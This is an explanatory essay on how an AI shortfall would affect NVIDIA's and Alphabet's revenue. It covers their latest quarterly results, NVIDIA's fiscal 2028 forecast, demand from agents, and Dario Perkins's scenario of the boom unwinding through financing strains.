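# Could demand for AI tokens and compute keep Google and NVIDIA growing if AI falls short of expectations?

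## How Google and NVIDIA earn their money and where AI enters

NVIDIA is an American company that designs most of the chips that run artificial intelligence (AI). It started with graphics chips for video games, which is why its main product is called a GPU (graphics processing unit). Google runs the most widely used search engine and earns about half of its revenue from it, mostly by selling advertisements. It also rents out computers over the internet through Google Cloud, develops the Gemini family of AI models, and designs its own AI chip, the TPU (tensor processing unit). Google's parent company, Alphabet, publishes the accounts for all of these businesses, so financial figures for Google are in practice Alphabet's.

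Both companies are growing very fast for their size. In their latest quarters, NVIDIA's revenue doubled and Alphabet's grew by about 25%, with AI behind nearly all of NVIDIA's increase and much of Alphabet's. Many people expect this growth to continue for years. Others think AI will disappoint the people paying for it, perhaps even as the technology keeps improving. How such a disappointment would affect each company's sales depends on its place in the chain of payments that begins when someone uses an AI model.

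### Tokens and compute

AI models process text in small pieces called *tokens*, each a short word or a fragment of a longer one. They break images and sound into tokens too. Developers usually charge business customers by the token. Rijo (2026), in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*, reported that Google's models were handling nearly 32 billion tokens a minute through its APIs (the connections that let other companies' software use a model), 40% more than three months earlier. That is about 46 trillion tokens a day.

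Every token requires *compute*, the processing capacity that AI uses. Developers need it for both training and inference. *Training* builds the model. Thousands of chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers until its output is good enough, and the developer pays for this before the model brings in any revenue. *Inference* means running the finished model to answer requests, so its cost rises and falls with the number of tokens that people or their software request. Spending on training can grow even if a company gains no users.

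Blackwood (2026) notes in *Nvidia third-quarter revenue doubles to $115.8 billion* that NVIDIA does not report sales for training and inference separately, so any figure for the split is an estimate. The split matters because weak demand from users would reduce inference first, whereas a developer that lost confidence in ever larger models would cut training.

### One dollar from the user to the chip

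Suppose a business pays a model company, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, one dollar for tokens. The model company rents much of its compute from a cloud provider, which owns the data centres. In this invented example, it spends 60 cents of the dollar on that rent.

The cloud provider now has 60 cents of revenue. Some of it pays for electricity and staff, some is profit, and some has to recover what the provider spent on buildings and machines. Spending on assets like these, which last for years, is called *capital expenditure*, or capex. Suppose capex accounts for 30 of the 60 cents, which is again an invented figure. Alphabet plans to put around 60% of its capex into servers and the rest into data centres and networking equipment, according to S&P Global (2026). At that ratio, 18 cents of the original dollar pay for servers.

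If NVIDIA supplied the whole server, it would collect those 18 cents. Its gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of making the product) is about 75%, so it would keep 13 or 14 cents and pay the rest to the firms that make its chips and memory. If the server held Google's TPUs instead, NVIDIA would collect nothing.

One dollar of spending has produced $1.78 of revenue: a dollar for the model company, 60 cents for the cloud provider and 18 cents for NVIDIA. Adding up the revenues of AI companies therefore overstates what users pay. The dollar also doesn't have to come from a user. A model company can pay its cloud bill with investors' money, and advertising has to cover the cost when Google's search engine writes an AI answer for someone who pays nothing.

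The larger complication is that the payments happen in nearly the reverse order. The cloud provider buys the server first, NVIDIA records the sale around the time it delivers the machine, and users' payments arrive over the following years. So NVIDIA's revenue in a given quarter depends mostly on what its customers expect users to pay later, and much less on what users are paying now. Chip sales can boom before users start paying, and they can fall while use is still growing if buyers decide they have enough machines for the growth they expect.

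In its results for the quarter to July, NVIDIA (2026) quoted Jensen Huang, its founder and chief executive at the time, as saying, "Now, compute is revenue." NVIDIA earns revenue when it delivers the hardware, but its customers earn revenue from that hardware only when somebody pays for the tokens. The risk of a shortfall lies between delivery and that payment.

### NVIDIA's latest quarter

NVIDIA names each fiscal year after the calendar year in which it ends, in late January, so fiscal 2027 covers most of calendar 2026. NVIDIA reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the third quarter of fiscal 2027, up from $57.0 billion a year earlier. The breakdown by customer type comes from its regulatory filing, as summarised in secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). The growth rate for hyperscalers is calculated from the year-earlier figure of $35.1 billion in NVIDIA's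 quarterly table.

| NVIDIA, quarter to 25 October 2026 | Revenue | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres | $107.6bn | +110% |
| of which hyperscalers | $60.1bn | +71% |
| of which AI clouds, industry and enterprise | $47.5bn | +195% |
| Everything else | $8.2bn | +42% |
| **Total** | **$115.8bn** | **+103%** |

*Hyperscalers* are the few very large operators of data centres; Fortune (2026) gave Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta as examples. *AI clouds* are newer companies, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, whose main business is renting out AI chips. NVIDIA groups AI clouds with industrial firms and other enterprises that run their own AI data centres. It reports everything else as "Edge Computing", which is mostly existing business under a new name. Our World in Data compared eight quarters under the old and new headings and found that Edge Computing equals the sum of NVIDIA's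 former segments outside data centres: gaming, professional graphics, cars and a few smaller items.

Data centres bring in about 93% of NVIDIA's revenue and accounted for 96% of its growth over the year ($56.4 billion of $58.8 billion). If data-centre sales had stayed flat while everything else grew as it did, total revenue would have risen by about 4%. Sales from games, cars and robots are currently too small to make up for a bad year in AI.

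AI clouds, industry and enterprise contributed more of the data-centre increase ($31.4 billion) than hyperscalers did ($25.0 billion), from less than half the starting point. That could matter in a downturn, because a hyperscaler can buy chips with the profits of an established business, while a young AI cloud generally has to borrow. The boundary between the groups can shift, though. When NVIDIA introduced these categories, it reported $37.4 billion in sales to AI clouds, industry and enterprise for the quarter to April 2026. A quarter later, it reported $32.2 billion for the same three months, having moved $5.2 billion to hyperscalers. The total did not change, but the group's 195% growth rate deserves some caution because reclassification removed about a seventh of its reported sales for that quarter.

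### Alphabet's latest quarter

Alphabet's year follows the calendar. The figures for its third quarter appear in Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

| Alphabet, quarter to 30 September 2026 | Revenue | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Google Services | $96.3bn | +11% |
| of which Search and other | $63.4bn | +12% |
| Google Cloud | $30.7bn | +103% |
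| **Total** | **$127.6bn** | **+25%** |

(About $0.6 billion of the total falls outside the two main segments.)

Google Services, the older business, includes Search, YouTube, ads on other companies' websites, and subscriptions. Search advertisers typically pay per click. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) describes two measures from Alphabet's quarterly filing. *Paid clicks* counts users' clicks on ads across Google's own sites and apps, and *cost-per-click* is the revenue from those clicks divided by their number. Paid clicks rose 8% over the year and cost-per-click rose 4%, which together give the 12% growth in Search shown in the table (1.08 × 1.04 ≈ 1.12).

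That calculation doesn't include tokens. AI affects Search indirectly. It is a cost of answering questions, and it may lead people to ask Google more questions or to ask them somewhere else.

Google earns money directly from AI through Google Cloud, which rents out computing and sells software to businesses. Demand for AI infrastructure and AI services led Cloud's growth, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet's Cloud Revenue More Than Doubles as Net Income Falls* (2026). Cloud makes up 24% of Alphabet's revenue, but it contributed about 60% of the past year's revenue growth (about $15.6 billion of $25.3 billion) because it doubled while the rest of the company grew by about 10%.

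By the same test as for NVIDIA, Alphabet's revenue would have grown by about 9% instead of 25% if Cloud revenue had stayed flat and everything else had grown as it did. That would still be an ordinary good year for a large company. For comparison, Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2025), said a year earlier that quarterly revenue had doubled in five years, or about 15% growth a year.

A 10% fall in data-centre sales would cut NVIDIA's total revenue by 9.3%, while the same fall in Cloud sales would cut Alphabet's by 2.4%.

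In these calculations, Cloud stands for Alphabet's AI business and Services for the rest, which is only roughly right. Cloud also sells storage, databases and office software that businesses would want even without AI. Services includes Gemini subscriptions, as well as advertising, which AI could help or hurt. So although the 24% is a fair measure of how much Alphabet earns from cloud customers, it is a poor measure of how much AI could affect the company.

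### What would count as a shortfall

A *shortfall* means that AI fails to meet current commercial expectations. This could happen in four ways, which would affect the chain of payments at different points.

The most familiar way AI could fall short is slower adoption, where fewer people and businesses use AI than data centre builders planned for, or they use it less. The model company first sells fewer tokens, then rents less compute, and its cloud provider orders fewer chips. How many fewer depends on the *installed base*, meaning all the AI compute in service at a given time. If the installed base can already handle the demand, its owners only need to buy chips to replace those they take out of service. These purchases are called *replacement demand*.

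Prices could also fall faster than expected, in which case revenue would disappoint even if use met every forecast. The 40% rise in Google's API traffic over three months would have added no revenue if the average price had fallen 29% over the same period. The effect of lower prices on revenue depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by one percent. A price cut raises total revenue if the elasticity is above one and reduces it if the elasticity is below one.

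If financing tightened, lenders and shareholders would decline to pay for the next data centre, even if user demand stayed strong. NVIDIA would probably be affected sooner than a model company with paying customers, because buyers need the money for chips years before the chips have earned it back. The effect would be worse wherever a supplier has been investing in its own customers, lending to them or guaranteeing their debts. Under this arrangement, called *circular financing*, some of the supplier's money comes back to it as sales, and those sales are at risk if the supplier stops its support.

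Finally, technical progress could slow, so that each new model improves too little on the last to justify the cost of training it. Developers would then train less, but inference might keep growing for years as businesses found more uses for existing models.

Several of these could happen at once. Slower adoption, for example, could lead to tighter financing within weeks. But they can also happen separately, and AI can fall short of expectations without the technology failing. A new model that did the same work with a tenth of the compute would be an engineering success, but it could bring the faster price fall described above for anyone who had just borrowed money to build data centres.

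### Slower growth, falling revenue, profit and share prices

Sales can keep rising while their growth slows, but people arguing about an AI bubble often treat slower growth as if it meant falling sales. Gerut (2026) reported in *Alphabet's Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion* that Google Search's growth slowed from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 17% in the second and 12% in the third. Search still took in nearly $7 billion more in the third quarter than a year before.

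NVIDIA expects revenue of $130 billion this quarter, give or take 3%. That would be 91% more than a year earlier, so annual growth would slow from 103% even as revenue rose by $14 billion from the previous quarter. However, secwatch.observer noted that the current quarter includes an extra week, which would account for most of the 12% rise from the previous quarter. Average weekly revenue would rise only about 4%, from $8.9 billion in the 13 weeks to October to about $9.3 billion. NVIDIA comfortably beat its last forecast, so actual growth may be higher.

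Whether growth counts as a shortfall depends on what was expected. NVIDIA's management now forecasts 75% growth for fiscal 2028, according to *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations* (Wheatley, 2026). Growth of 30% that year would fall far short of the forecast but still give the company the highest revenue in its history.

Contracts can delay the effect of weaker demand on both revenue and costs. A company's *backlog* is the value of signed customer contracts that it has not yet counted as revenue. Alphabet's was $567.7 billion at the end of September, according to Rijo's account of the filing. *Purchase commitments* are what a company has promised to buy from its suppliers, and Alphabet had $924.4 billion of them. If demand weakened, the backlog would support revenue for a while, provided customers could still pay, but the commitments would keep costs high.

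Profit can fall even when revenue grows. Alphabet's revenue rose 25% and its operating income, the profit from running the business, rose 30%, but its net income fell 24%. This was mostly because Alphabet recorded a loss of $8.7 billion on its shares in other companies, compared with a gain of $10.7 billion a year earlier. At NVIDIA, gains on shareholdings added $23.7 billion before tax to profit in the first half of fiscal 2027, when net income was $118.0 billion. Falling share prices for AI companies could therefore reduce both companies' profits even if neither lost a customer. Alphabet's *free cash flow*, which is cash from operations minus capital expenditure, was negative in the same quarter even though the company made a profit.

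Share prices are even further removed, since they depend on how results compare with expectations. Alphabet's shares fell more than 11% within hours of announcing that 25% increase in revenue. Analysts had wanted 15% growth from Search and got 12%, Gerut reported, and investors disliked the spending. NVIDIA's shares rose more than 4% when its finance chief, Colette Kress, presented the quarter's results. A crash in either share price would, by itself, be very weak evidence about revenue.

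### Google as NVIDIA's customer and competitor

Google and NVIDIA overlap in the AI supply chain. Google Cloud was among the first operators to run racks of Vera Rubin, NVIDIA's newest system, and it rents NVIDIA's chips to customers. It also equips its data centres with Google's own chips, called TPUs, for Google's models and for customers, and has begun selling complete TPU systems to other companies. *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026) lists these sales among the sources of Cloud's growth.

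NVIDIA's high gross margin gives Google a reason to make its own chip, the TPU. Of every $100 Google pays NVIDIA, about $75 is gross profit, the amount left after NVIDIA's direct cost of supplying the goods. Google cannot save all of that by using TPUs, because it has to pay to design the chip and pay partners to help make it, but it could still save a lot.

The same shortfall could therefore affect the two companies differently. If money became tight, Google might move more of its work onto TPUs to save on capital expenditure, and NVIDIA would lose those sales on top of the ones already lost to weaker demand. If NVIDIA responded by cutting its prices, Google would pay less for GPUs but face more competition in selling TPUs.

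The effects on revenue would not cancel out in either case. When Google replaces a $100 purchase from NVIDIA with a TPU for its own use, NVIDIA loses $100 of revenue and Alphabet gains none, because Google has lowered its costs without selling anything.

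## The case that both companies would keep growing

The best-known optimists about NVIDIA and Google argue that AI won't disappoint, rather than that the two companies would grow even if it did. But some of their reasons would still apply if they were partly wrong, because sales can hold up despite a fair amount of bad news when customers are waiting to buy.

Jensen Huang and Colette Kress, NVIDIA's chief executive and finance chief, have made the case in the most detail. They say that customers want more compute than the industry can make, and that AI will need far more of it per user as software takes on longer tasks. They also expect cheaper tokens to open up new uses, and ordinary companies to build AI into what they already do. Both have an obvious interest in being believed, but they also see customers' plans that outsiders don't.

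### NVIDIA's forecast for fiscal 2028

On NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), held on 26 August, Kress said that the company expected revenue to grow by about 70% in fiscal 2028. This was NVIDIA's first forecast for a full year ahead, and it implied revenue of $690 billion to $700 billion. Analysts had been expecting growth of 44%, to roughly $570 billion, according to *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026).

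On 17 November NVIDIA raised the forecast to about 75%. Management attributed the change to rising demand and more support from suppliers, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Raises Fiscal 2028 Growth Outlook to 75% as AI Demand Holds* (2026). EconoTimes' *Nvidia CFO Reaffirms 75% Fiscal 2028 Revenue-Growth Outlook After Huang's Return* (2026) reported that Kress repeated the 75% on 1 December and pointed out that it applies to a higher fiscal 2027 base. Including the current quarter's forecast, fiscal 2027 revenue should be roughly $424 billion, so 75% growth would bring fiscal 2028 revenue to about $740 billion. That is about $45 billion more than the August forecast implied, and about half of the difference comes from the higher base.

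NVIDIA raised the forecast after Huang resigned on 12 November over his personal conduct and before the board reinstated him on 22 November. *Nvidia says Q4 sales—the first Jensen-free quarter—will beat Wall Street targets* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that the shares had already fallen more than 36% in a month. Management badly wanted to reassure investors, so the extra five points should be treated with some caution. But Kress stood by them after Huang had returned and the immediate pressure had eased.

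The forecast is demanding, since revenue of $740 billion works out at about $14.2 billion a week, about 50% more than the $9.3 billion a week that NVIDIA expects this quarter. But it is roughly in line with the largest customers' spending plans. Kress said in August that the top five hyperscalers' capital expenditure would rise from nearly $800 billion in 2026 to $1.3 trillion in 2027, an increase of more than 60%.

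NVIDIA's short-range revenue forecasts have recently been too low. It expected $108 billion for the quarter that ended in October, and its revenue was $115.8 billion. It makes these forecasts about two months before a quarter ends, when it has already received most of the orders. Nobody yet knows how accurately NVIDIA can forecast a whole year.

### More orders than chips

Kress described the 70% as "supply-constrained", meaning that it was NVIDIA's estimate of what it could deliver, which was less than customers wanted. She said customers' forecasts pointed to "our growth doubling next year", which analysts on the call took to mean that demand would grow by 100%. Huang did not correct that figure, but when an analyst asked him what growth would be without supply limits, he said only that it would be "a lot higher".

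If the analysts understood Kress correctly, customers want $200 of NVIDIA's products next year for every $100 they buy this year, and NVIDIA can supply $170. Customers could then cancel $30 of the $200, or 15%, and NVIDIA would still sell everything it could make. Under the newer forecast of 75% growth, they could cancel 12.5%, or more if demand has also risen since August, as NVIDIA says it has.

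So a mild disappointment would shorten the queue for chips before it reduced the number sold, which is the optimists' most direct answer to a shortfall. A cushion of 12% to 15% wouldn't help much in a severe shortfall, and it would protect sales volumes better than prices. Some of next year's growth will come from price increases that take effect in the first quarter, and NVIDIA might find those harder to keep if customers were no longer competing for chips.

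Kress expects supply to remain the limiting factor until at least the end of fiscal 2028. Huang said that the entire supply chain was running at full capacity, and that developers often have to secure land, power and buildings two or three years ahead. NVIDIA has made $390 billion of supply commitments to get the parts it needs, and Kress said on the November call that its supply agreements extend through the end of the decade (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Kress treats these commitments as a reason for confidence in the forecast, because NVIDIA has already reserved much of what it plans to sell.

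Huang has made the shortage argument before, and it held up. When NVIDIA reported results in November 2025, he said "cloud GPUs are sold out". NVIDIA's quarterly revenue doubled over the following year, and according to Kress, customers were still short of chips at the end of it.

Demand also comes from a wider range of customers than it used to. In August 2025, a single AI lab was driving the build-out, according to Huang's account in NVIDIA's results a year later. Now several labs are expanding at once, and customers other than hyperscalers make up about half of the data-centre business. Sales for sovereign AI, NVIDIA's term for computing that a country wants under its own control, more than tripled in a year. Some buyers have also made commitments that extend well beyond fiscal 2028. Kress said that OpenAI's existing and planned commitments run through 2030. With such a range of customers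 waiting, NVIDIA could offer chips that one cancelled to another.

The stock market fell sharply in November without any comparable news of cancelled orders. *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq lost 10% in a week and NVIDIA's shares lost 23%. Dan Ives, a technology analyst who has long been bullish on AI, called this a "panic driven sell-off". He blamed the Democrats' election victory, the backlash against data centres, Huang's departure and the Federal Reserve's stance on interest rates, among other things. None of these is a fall in demand for compute, although higher interest rates make it more expensive to borrow for a data centre. Ives was advising people about shares, though, not forecasting sales. Croucher adds that even the European Central Bank, which is worried about the debt behind the build-out, found that hyperscalers' earnings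 had broadly kept pace with expectations.

### Agents and the compute behind each user

When someone asks a chatbot a question, the model usually produces one answer and stops. An *agent* is software that uses a model to carry out a task, such as finding and fixing a bug in a program. It makes a plan, runs other software, reads the results and tries again if something went wrong. Each step uses additional tokens. Huang told analysts in August that an agent probably needs 15 to 100 times as much compute as is needed when a person uses the model directly, depending on the problem.

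If Huang is right, compute use can grow much larger without any new users. Suppose 100 people each use one unit of compute a day. Ten of them start giving their work to agents and, at the low end of his range, use 15 units each. The total rises from 100 units to 240. If 50 of the other 90 people then stop using AI, the total is still 190 units, nearly twice the original amount with half the users. At the high end of the range, the ten people using agents would use 1,000 units by themselves.

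Demand for compute could therefore grow rapidly even if adoption slowed, provided the remaining users were the heavy ones. Huang expects agents to push usage well beyond this. NVIDIA has about 40,000 employees, and he talked about it having 400,000 or even 4 million agents, all running continuously. He also believed most AI use had become agentic in the month before the call.

Huang cited no measurements for his estimate, and the top of his range is nearly seven times the bottom. It's an informed guess by someone who sells the chips. An increase is easy to believe, since an agent does more computing than a single answer requires. But customers will only pay for a task that takes 15 times the compute if the task is worth a lot more to them or compute gets much cheaper.

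### Cheaper tokens and more revenue per data centre

NVIDIA's Kress told analysts that Vera Rubin, the system NVIDIA began shipping in August, produces tokens at one thirty-fifth of the cost of its predecessor, Grace Blackwell Ultra. If developers passed on the whole saving, a job that used $35 worth of tokens would cost $1. There must be many jobs that a business would pay $1 for but not $35, and the optimists expect enough of them to more than make up for the lower price. Whether they do depends on the price elasticity of demand.

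NVIDIA could also grow without customers building more data centres, by earning more from the same capacity. The industry measures capacity by the electrical power a data centre can draw, in gigawatts; one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. Kress gave figures for how much NVIDIA could earn per gigawatt with each generation of its hardware.

| Generation | NVIDIA's potential revenue per gigawatt |
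|---|---|
| Hopper | about $18bn |
| Blackwell | $25bn |
| Vera Rubin | $40bn |

If customers built as many gigawatts as before but filled them with Vera Rubin instead of Blackwell, NVIDIA's revenue from those sites could rise by 60%. Much of the increase comes from selling more kinds of equipment, including general-purpose processors and networking as well as GPUs. The $40 billion is what NVIDIA calls its revenue opportunity, so NVIDIA would earn less from a customer who bought some of that equipment elsewhere. Huang expects the figure to be higher for later generations.

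Customers will pay more per gigawatt only if they can sell what the hardware produces. Huang says they can, and that AI companies are now "generating profitable tokens". He also said he had heard, without saying where, that $50 billion data centres were paying for themselves in less than a year. If that were typical, it would be hard to build too many of them.

### AI in products that people already use

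Businesses could keep paying for AI even if it doesn't transform the economy. Most of the examples Kress gave on NVIDIA's August call were of established companies improving something they already did. Samsung uses NVIDIA's software for some of the calculations involved in making chips, and Amazon plans to use NVIDIA's robotics software in warehouses. Trading firms run their models on NVIDIA's hardware. Companies like these would probably keep using AI even if it never got much better than it is now.

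So far, however, this business is small by NVIDIA's standards. Over twelve months, the car industry spent $8 billion on NVIDIA equipment for its own premises, and finance, manufacturing and health care together spent $7 billion. That $15 billion is about a sixth of NVIDIA's data-centre revenue in the July quarter alone. These figures exclude the compute that many companies rent from cloud providers.

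Google is better placed to benefit, because it can put AI into products that a huge number of people already use. People see AI answers at the top of a search page when they were going to search anyway, and advertisers pay for those searches. Slow adoption of new AI products might therefore do little harm to Google's largest business, which grew by 12% over the past year with AI answers already in place.

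Alphabet's Sundar Pichai argued in July 2024 that investing too little in AI was a far greater risk for Google than investing too much, since Google could use spare infrastructure across its other businesses. Alphabet was spending much less then. His argument is also better evidence that Google could limit waste than that it would keep growing. If Google moved idle servers from Cloud to Search, it could avoid buying new ones for Search, but it wouldn't recover the revenue it had expected from cloud customers.

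### How earlier forecasts turned out

Optimists can point out that AI mostly hasn't fallen short, despite years of predictions that it would. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of forecasts, including his own. He found that the general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events) had underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious. Only the leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, and not by much. If they said something would happen in six months, it tended to take six to 18.

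Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI's progress. Todd had predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it scored 94% by September. More than 1,000 AI researchers surveyed in December 2024 gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an open problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems, a short list of famous math questions. By Todd's account, AI seems to have solved one of those in September 2026, and by October it had solved hundreds of other important open problems.

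Forecasts of revenue and use were also too low, which is more relevant to Google and NVIDIA. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) by the end of 2026, but the two companies passed $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected workers to use AI for 4% of their tasks by the end of 2025, but the real figure was 5.7%. Todd and most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not have large effects on GDP or employment by now. That fits the optimists' view quite well, since AI companies' sales grew this much while the wider economy carried on roughly as normal.

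Forecasts could still be too optimistic. Todd's own median forecast for the revenue of frontier AI companies, $225 billion by the end of 2026, may turn out too high. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) assessed their own well-known scenario, *AI 2027*, in which AI advances extremely fast. They found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. But their revenue forecast was too low. The scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

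All this is good evidence that the technology has improved faster, and that customers have paid more for it, than most people expected. It is much weaker evidence that the data centres will earn back their cost. The five largest hyperscalers are spending nearly $800 billion this year, so OpenAI and Anthropic could comfortably beat a revenue forecast of $90 billion and still not bring in enough to justify building on that scale. This comparison isn't a fair test of profitability, because data centres last for years and serve many other customers.

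Using Todd's results to predict chip sales has another problem. Whether AI falls short depends on what the people paying for the data centres expected, not on what superforecasters expected. Of the groups in Todd's review, company leaders were closest to those spending decisions, and they were a little too optimistic. Even a delay of a few months, which would hardly change a forecast's score, could matter a lot to a company that has borrowed money to buy chips.

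### What the optimists are assuming

Unmet demand protects growth only if customers would pay for all the chips they say they want. A buyer worried about a shortage might ask for more than it needs. The optimists also assume that when one customer cuts back, another will take its place, which wouldn't happen if they all cut back together. Buyers also have to keep finding the money, and Kress expects about a quarter of NVIDIA's business next year to come from AI labs that NVIDIA is helping to finance.

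For both companies to keep growing, demand for tokens has to rise faster than their price falls, and agents have to do work that is worth the extra compute. Even that may not be enough for NVIDIA. If customers added the same amount of compute every year, the world's supply would keep growing, but NVIDIA's sales would stay flat unless it could charge more. NVIDIA also has to keep too many customers from switching to other chips, including Google's TPUs. Google needs people to keep clicking on ads after reading an AI answer, and it needs its cloud customers to be able to pay for what they have ordered.

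## The case that growth would stall or reverse

Most sceptics about AI's finances accept that the technology works but doubt its financing. Some think much of the industry's revenue is investment that technology companies pass to one another, so that revenue would shrink as soon as they invested less. NVIDIA's sales could then drop and stay down. Others think people and businesses do want the compute but will need it later than the companies building it have assumed, which would give NVIDIA a bad year or two before growth returned.

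### Revenue that comes from investment

Dario Perkins, an economist at the investment research firm TS Lombard, has made the recycling argument in detail. In *Dario Perkins on the AI capex debate* (2026), written in May, he accepted that AI revenue was surging and demand for compute was extremely strong, but he attributed most of both to the industry's own spending. Hyperscalers were about to spend roughly $700 billion on data centres in 2026, and that spending would be revenue for other companies. Some of the money came back to the hyperscalers as orders from model companies such as OpenAI, or as gains on their shares in those customers.

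This is not wrong in itself, since every supplier's revenue is somebody else's spending. Perkins is concerned with whether a growing share of the money comes from households and ordinary businesses outside the industry. On 22 October he published a scenario for how the boom might end. 董's *AI崩盘终极推演* (roughly, "The AI crash, played out to the end") describes it at length. By then, Perkins wrote, the outside share had hardly risen. OpenAI and Anthropic got about 80% of their revenue from 1% of their customers, most of which were loss-making AI start-ups funded by venture capital.

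That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose a start-up pays Anthropic $120 for tokens and charges its own users $100 for the result. The start-up loses money, but five-sixths of what Anthropic receives still comes from people who wanted the product. If investors withdrew, the start-up would have to raise its prices or use fewer tokens, and Anthropic would probably lose only part of the $120.

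The European Central Bank wrote in the foreword to its *Financial Stability Review* (2026) that circular financing is "making intrinsic demand hard to gauge". This makes it hard for Perkins to show that outside demand is small, or for NVIDIA to show that it is large.

### How slower growth could turn into a fall

Perkins argues that a slowdown in the growth of AI spending would be enough to cause trouble, even if spending never fell. He calls this the "second derivative problem", after the calculus term for how quickly a rate of change is changing. He compares it with the American mortgage crisis of the 2000s, which in his view began when house prices stopped rising fast, before they fell.

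The weak point is the AI labs' contracts with data-centre operators. A lab promises to pay an operator billions of dollars over several years. The operator borrows against that promise to build the data centre, and the lab counts on raising more money to make the payments.

Suppose a lab's compute bill is $100 this year. Its users pay $60 and investors supply the other $40. Next year the bill and the revenue from users both double, to $200 and $120, so the lab needs $80 from investors. If they put in $60, which is half as much again as this year, the lab is still $20 short. The data centre operator that the lab pays for compute may then miss a loan payment, lenders become wary of financing the next data centre, and NVIDIA loses that sale.

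If users' payments grew faster than the bills, to $180 in the second year, say, the lab would need only $20 from investors. Something like this may be happening at Anthropic. *An AI slowdown that takes some air out of the exuberance* (Ma, 2026) reports, from the company's filing for its stock-market listing, that its cash flow turned positive in the first half of 2026. Perkins treats the leading labs as unprofitable businesses that depend on constant fundraising. One good half-year doesn't refute him, but it is better than his scenario would suggest.

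### What could start it

Perkins lists six possible triggers and thinks that any one of them could be enough.

The most basic reason growth might stall is a shortage of revenue. Perkins cites studies estimating that annual revenue must reach $2.5 trillion to $3 trillion by 2030, about 14 times today's level, to earn a reasonable return on current spending. Revenue would have to grow about 93% a year for four years. NVIDIA and Google Cloud are both growing faster than that now, but few businesses could sustain that rate for so long. Perkins thinks such growth is close to impossible, especially as Chinese models that anyone can download win customers and most consumers resist paying for AI.

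He also worries about credit. Hyperscalers used to build with their own cash, but they now borrow for much of the additional spending. He expects AI companies to issue about $700 billion of new bonds in 2027, including $400 billion from hyperscalers.

A less obvious danger is that accounting rules make the boom look more profitable while data centres are being built. If a company buys $100 of servers that it expects to last five years, it records a cost of $20 a year, called *depreciation*, starting only when the data centre opens. Labs also don't record the cost of their leases until then. Perkins compares this to a mortgage with a low "teaser" rate for the first few years. He thinks AI companies' accounts could look very different within 12 months as more data centres open.

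Stock-market listings could have a similar effect by showing outsiders how the labs make and spend their money. Perkins adds that a wave of listings often comes near the top of a boom. The ECB has warned that large listings could signal late-cycle exuberance, according to Euronews' *ECB draws parallels between AI boom and dotcom bubble* (2026). Anthropic has listed since Perkins wrote, and the cash flow in its filing was one of the more encouraging numbers of the autumn. OpenAI has postponed its listing until 2027.

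The chip industry also tends to swing between shortage and glut. When final demand weakens, each buyer along the supply chain cuts its orders and runs down its stocks, so orders fall further at every step. Economists call this the *bullwhip effect*. NVIDIA has been helping customers pay for its chips, which Perkins thinks makes it more exposed.

His last trigger is politics. About 55% of Americans want AI development to slow down, and only 13% oppose a slowdown. He thinks a serious accident could turn this opinion into strict regulation.

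The six triggers overlap, so the risk of a crash is smaller than adding up their separate chances would suggest. For example, disappointing revenue would make credit more expensive, and a public listing would reveal both problems at once.

### Perkins's estimates of the damage

In Perkins's scenario, the boom ends in early 2028. NVIDIA's fiscal 2028 ends in late January of that year, so NVIDIA could meet its forecast of 75% growth and Perkins could still be right. He admits nobody can know the date, according to 东方财富网's *AI泡沫破裂有多恐怖* (2026), and advises investors against betting on a crash too early.

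He estimates that technology shares would fall by 40%, other American shares by 20% and the S&P 500 index of large companies by 30%, for a total loss of about $20 trillion. These percentages are roughly consistent. Technology makes up about 40% of the American market by value, so a 40% fall in technology shares and a 20% fall in the rest would lower the whole market by 28%.

Lenders would lose far less, between $125 billion and $190 billion. Perkins starts with $2.9 trillion of AI-related debt and treats a quarter of it, about $725 billion, as exposed. He assumes that borrowers default on 35% of that, roughly $254 billion, between 2028 and 2030, and that lenders recover a quarter to a half of what they are owed. The losses are proportional to the default rate, so they would double if it reached 70%.

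Perkins expects technology investment in early 2028 to be about three percentage points of GDP higher than in 2023, and assumes that the whole increase then disappears. Much of the equipment comes from abroad, so imports would fall too, which would limit the fall in GDP to about 2%. Around 800,000 jobs linked to building data centres would be lost. Perkins still calls this a mild recession, like those of 1990 and 2001, because households and most businesses haven't borrowed too much and the Federal Reserve has plenty of room to cut interest rates.

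If technology investment went back to its 2023 share of the economy, NVIDIA would be hit hard, because most of the spending behind its growth since then would disappear. 董 and 东方财富网 give no estimate from Perkins for NVIDIA's sales. Google would be safer. Perkins expects the hyperscalers to survive and the heaviest damage to fall on AI clouds, Oracle, independent labs, and construction and equipment suppliers. But Google could survive and still stop growing, since AI labs are among its cloud customers.

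### Roach and the $10 trillion build-out

Stephen Roach, a former Morgan Stanley economist, concludes in *More to the Story than Nvidia* (2026) that the industry's building plans "won't happen". He cites a count of data-centre projects totalling about $10 trillion by 2032, or 3.6% of American GDP over seven years. Spending on canals, railways, electrification, highways and telecoms averaged 1.1% of GDP during their booms.

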